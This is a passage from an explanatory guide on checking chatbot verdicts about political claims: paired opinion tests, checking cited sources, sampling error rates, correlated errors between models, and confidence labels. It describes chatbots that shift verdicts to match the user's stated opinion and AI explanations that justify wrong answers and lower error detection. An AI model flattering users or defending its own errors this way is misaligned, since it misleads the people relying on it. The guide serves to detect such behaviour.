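The analyst may have a party preference too, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user could reproduce that preference in 200 verdicts. The simplest precaution is to leave opinions out of the prompt. To check whether a claim is misleading, "Does the record support this claim?" is better than "Why is this claim misleading?", which assumes that it is. Earlier messages and the memory feature in some chatbots can also reveal an opinion, so a new conversation with memory turned off is safer.

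To measure how a stated opinion affects a chatbot's verdicts, the analyst can ask about the same claim in two separate conversations, once with "I think this is true" and once with "I think this is false". If the verdict changes to match the opinion, the chatbot's agreement is not evidence for the claim. This doubles the number of prompts, but a sample of 40 claims is enough to reveal a strong tendency. If the verdict stays the same, the opinion had no visible effect on it, but the verdict may still be wrong.

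### Opening the cited source

The checks so far show what an answer depends on, but someone has to compare the answer with evidence to find out whether it is correct. If the chatbot cites a housing report, the analyst can find the passage and check that the number, place, period and definition match the claim. This catches invented references, misread tables and quotations that leave out a condition. It doesn't show that the report is accurate or that the chatbot chose a representative one. Searching for a source that contradicts the claim can help show whether the report is representative.

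*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people check AI answers and how long it takes them. The study gave 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The study does not report the values in the table's last column, but they follow from its figures for accuracy and acceptance.

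| Material for checking | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% |

At these speeds, an analyst would need about two and a half hours to check all 200 political claims with the full text and under an hour and a half with AI explanations. But if 20 of the verdicts were wrong, the analyst would catch about 15 of them with the full text and only about eight with the explanations.

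Most of this difference does not show in overall accuracy, which was 85.7% with the full article and 80.8% with the explanations. That gap was not statistically significant, because people with explanations also accepted nearly all of the right answers. They were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

The explanations were somewhat unfair to participants. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed it to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. Asking the model for arguments on both sides might have done less harm. Still, someone who asks a chatbot why its answer is right is, in effect, also asking it to justify that answer.

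The three paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts, such as where a study took place, but they may leave out too much when an answer combines several parts of a document. For such answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. The group with paragraphs also rejected about 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for the group with the full article.

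People who check an AI's sources sometimes still keep its wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants checked ChatGPT's sources in 30 cases, and in four of these they still ended with its incorrect answer. But checking helped more often than it failed. Of the 11 times participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they had checked sources in seven.

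### Choosing which verdicts to check

An analyst who can't check all 200 verdicts can check a random sample. The sample has to be random because the first 50 claims, or the 50 that look doubtful, may not resemble the rest. Suppose the analyst checks 50 verdicts and finds no errors. If a share p of verdicts is wrong, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

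A model that gets nearly 6% of its verdicts wrong will still show no errors in about one sample of 50 out of every 20. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of verdicts checked. Ruling out an error rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 checks with no errors. One error in 50 checks raises the upper limit to about 9%.

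The 6% limit applies to a large or continuing supply of claims. Here the analyst has checked a quarter of a fixed set, which is slightly more informative, but as many as ten of the 150 unchecked verdicts could still be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the analyst notices every error. Someone who catches only 74% of them, as the people with the full article did, could find none in 50 checks even if the true error rate were about 8%. The 50 checks would take just under 40 minutes at 46 seconds each.

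A random sample can easily miss a shortcut because it contains few of the cases where the shortcut fails. If a model tends to rate claims "false" because they come from Party B, the resulting errors will be true claims by Party B, and the sample may include only a handful of those. An analyst can't sort unchecked claims by whether they are true, but can sort them by party and verdict, then check the Party B claims rated "false", where these errors would be.

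Suppose that 50 of the 200 claims are in this group. The analyst checks 25 of them and finds ten errors, then checks 25 of the other 150 and finds one. Combining the samples gives 11 errors in 50, or 22%, which is too high because half of the checks went to a quarter of the claims. Scaling each sample up to its own group gives about 20 wrong verdicts in this group and 6 among the other claims, a total of 26, or 13% of the 200.

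*Testing on cases with known answers* lets the analyst also select claims by whether they are true. A useful set of 40 claims would have ten true and ten false ones from each party, with both official-sounding and casual wording in every group. A score of 36 out of 40 could come from one error in each group or from four errors on true claims by Party B, so the analyst should score each group separately. Ten claims per group are enough to reveal a large problem, but not to estimate a small error rate.

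Test claims with known answers take time to prepare. A model may do better on claims from published fact-checks than on new ones, because it may have seen the fact-checks in training or found them by searching. Recent claims that the analyst has personally checked against records are a better test, though a model can still pass by using a shortcut that works on the whole test set and fails later.

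### Why a second model may repeat the error

Asking another chatbot is a quick check that UZH suggests as an alternative to asking twice. In Germani and Spitale's own experiment, a second model would probably have confirmed the first one's biased rating, because all four models agreed less with a text when it was attributed to a person from China.

Comparing two chatbots' answers reveals only the errors they don't share, just as a reader who makes the same mistakes as an AI won't notice them. If each chatbot misjudges 20 of the same 200 claims, the comparison will reveal about 18 of the first chatbot's errors when the two sets of errors are independent, but only eight when they have 12 in common.

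Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set of questions, mostly with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

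Switching to another company's model helped little. After accounting for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed on errors only about two to seven percentage points more than models from different companies. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their designs and developers differed. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

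Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since models could choose an especially tempting wrong option for different reasons. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by calculating how often other models chose the same wrong answers to each question. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and measured shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

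They also estimated how different the models were by compressing pairs of their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. A compression program can store two texts together in less space if they contain similar sequences. Shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the most different, so choosing dissimilar models may roughly halve the excess of shared errors, but not eliminate it. Differences in the meaning of the answers were a poor predictor, with shared errors at about 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs. The evidence is observational, and nobody has yet shown that a group of models chosen this way makes fewer mistakes together.

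Forecasts show a stronger correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of the original error variance:

(1 + 2r) / 3

If three models' errors were independent, averaging their forecasts would leave a third of a single model's error variance. With a correlation of r = 0.77 between their errors, about 85% remains, so the second and third models add very little. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from earlier research. The comparison is fair only if the questions were similar, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whatever their methods.

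A good check should not depend on what the model learned. If a politician says that spending rose by 20%, but the budget shows a rise from 50 million to 58 million, a calculator gives 16% regardless of the politician's party. An original record, such as the budget, is also independent of the model. A news article that repeats the politician's figure does not independently confirm it. For mathematics, a proof-checking program can test every step against fixed rules, so persuasive wording does not affect the result.

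Each of these checks can also fail. A calculation can be correct but start from the wrong year's budget, and an official record can contain errors. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement in a machine-checked proof means what they wanted to prove. But these checks fail in different ways from the chatbot, so they are less likely to produce the same wrong answer.

### Whether people use the checks

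*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Of these, 94.7% said they verified some answers but not all, and only 14 people said they always did. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. The least common methods were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was, both of which have limits.

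People look less careful when their behaviour is observed. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users used references more than users of any other system tested, but they still hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. They were nonetheless highly satisfied. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a workplace survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work as a result. These findings can all be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify "some of the time".

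Checking only occasionally may be sensible, since people don't need to verify every recipe. The people Warren and colleagues surveyed took the stakes into account. Health ranked highest, with 79% saying it was important to know that a chatbot was unsure, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and trips. But considering the stakes only helps people judge when an error would do serious harm. If a chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer to an ordinary-looking question, they have no reason to start checking.

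Labels that report the chatbot's confidence could direct people to the answers that need checking. Warren and colleagues tested this with 5,151 people, who each saw one example chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions showed high or low confidence as a word or a percentage, and others showed sources. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions of a single example, so it doesn't show whether such labels would help people catch errors over months of use.

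People also disagreed about what the labels meant. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to, although the label was supposed to encourage checking. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small warning icon did not reduce trust in false health information.

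Automated fact-checks have more influence, whether they are right or wrong. In two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people's trust in true headlines rose when an AI fact-checker correctly confirmed them. When the verdict was wrong, people's trust shifted toward it by a small to medium amount. A fact-checking model that shares the first model's error could therefore leave people more misled than before they checked.

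### Matching the check to the task

For a rough overview of the 200 claims, the analyst may only need to delete the party labels and check 50 random verdicts. Before publishing a finding that one party lies more than the other, the analyst should also run the paired tests, check each combination of party and verdict, and read the original record for each claim cited individually.

| Task | If a mistake is cheap | If a mistake is costly |
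|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Open the cited source and find the passage | Find the original record and search for contrary evidence |
| Extracting or summarising | Check a few answers against the text | Read the full source, then remove or change the key passage and ask again |
| Labelling many texts | Hide irrelevant details and check a random sample | Add paired tests, unchanged reruns and known answers for each group |
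| Calculation or proof | Redo one step or estimate the result | Recalculate from the original data or use a proof checker |
| Interpreting an image | Ask about something the image cannot show | Have a specialist read the image before seeing the AI's answer |
| Advice or a second opinion | Ask without giving one's own view | Ask with opposite views, then consult someone qualified who has not seen the answers |
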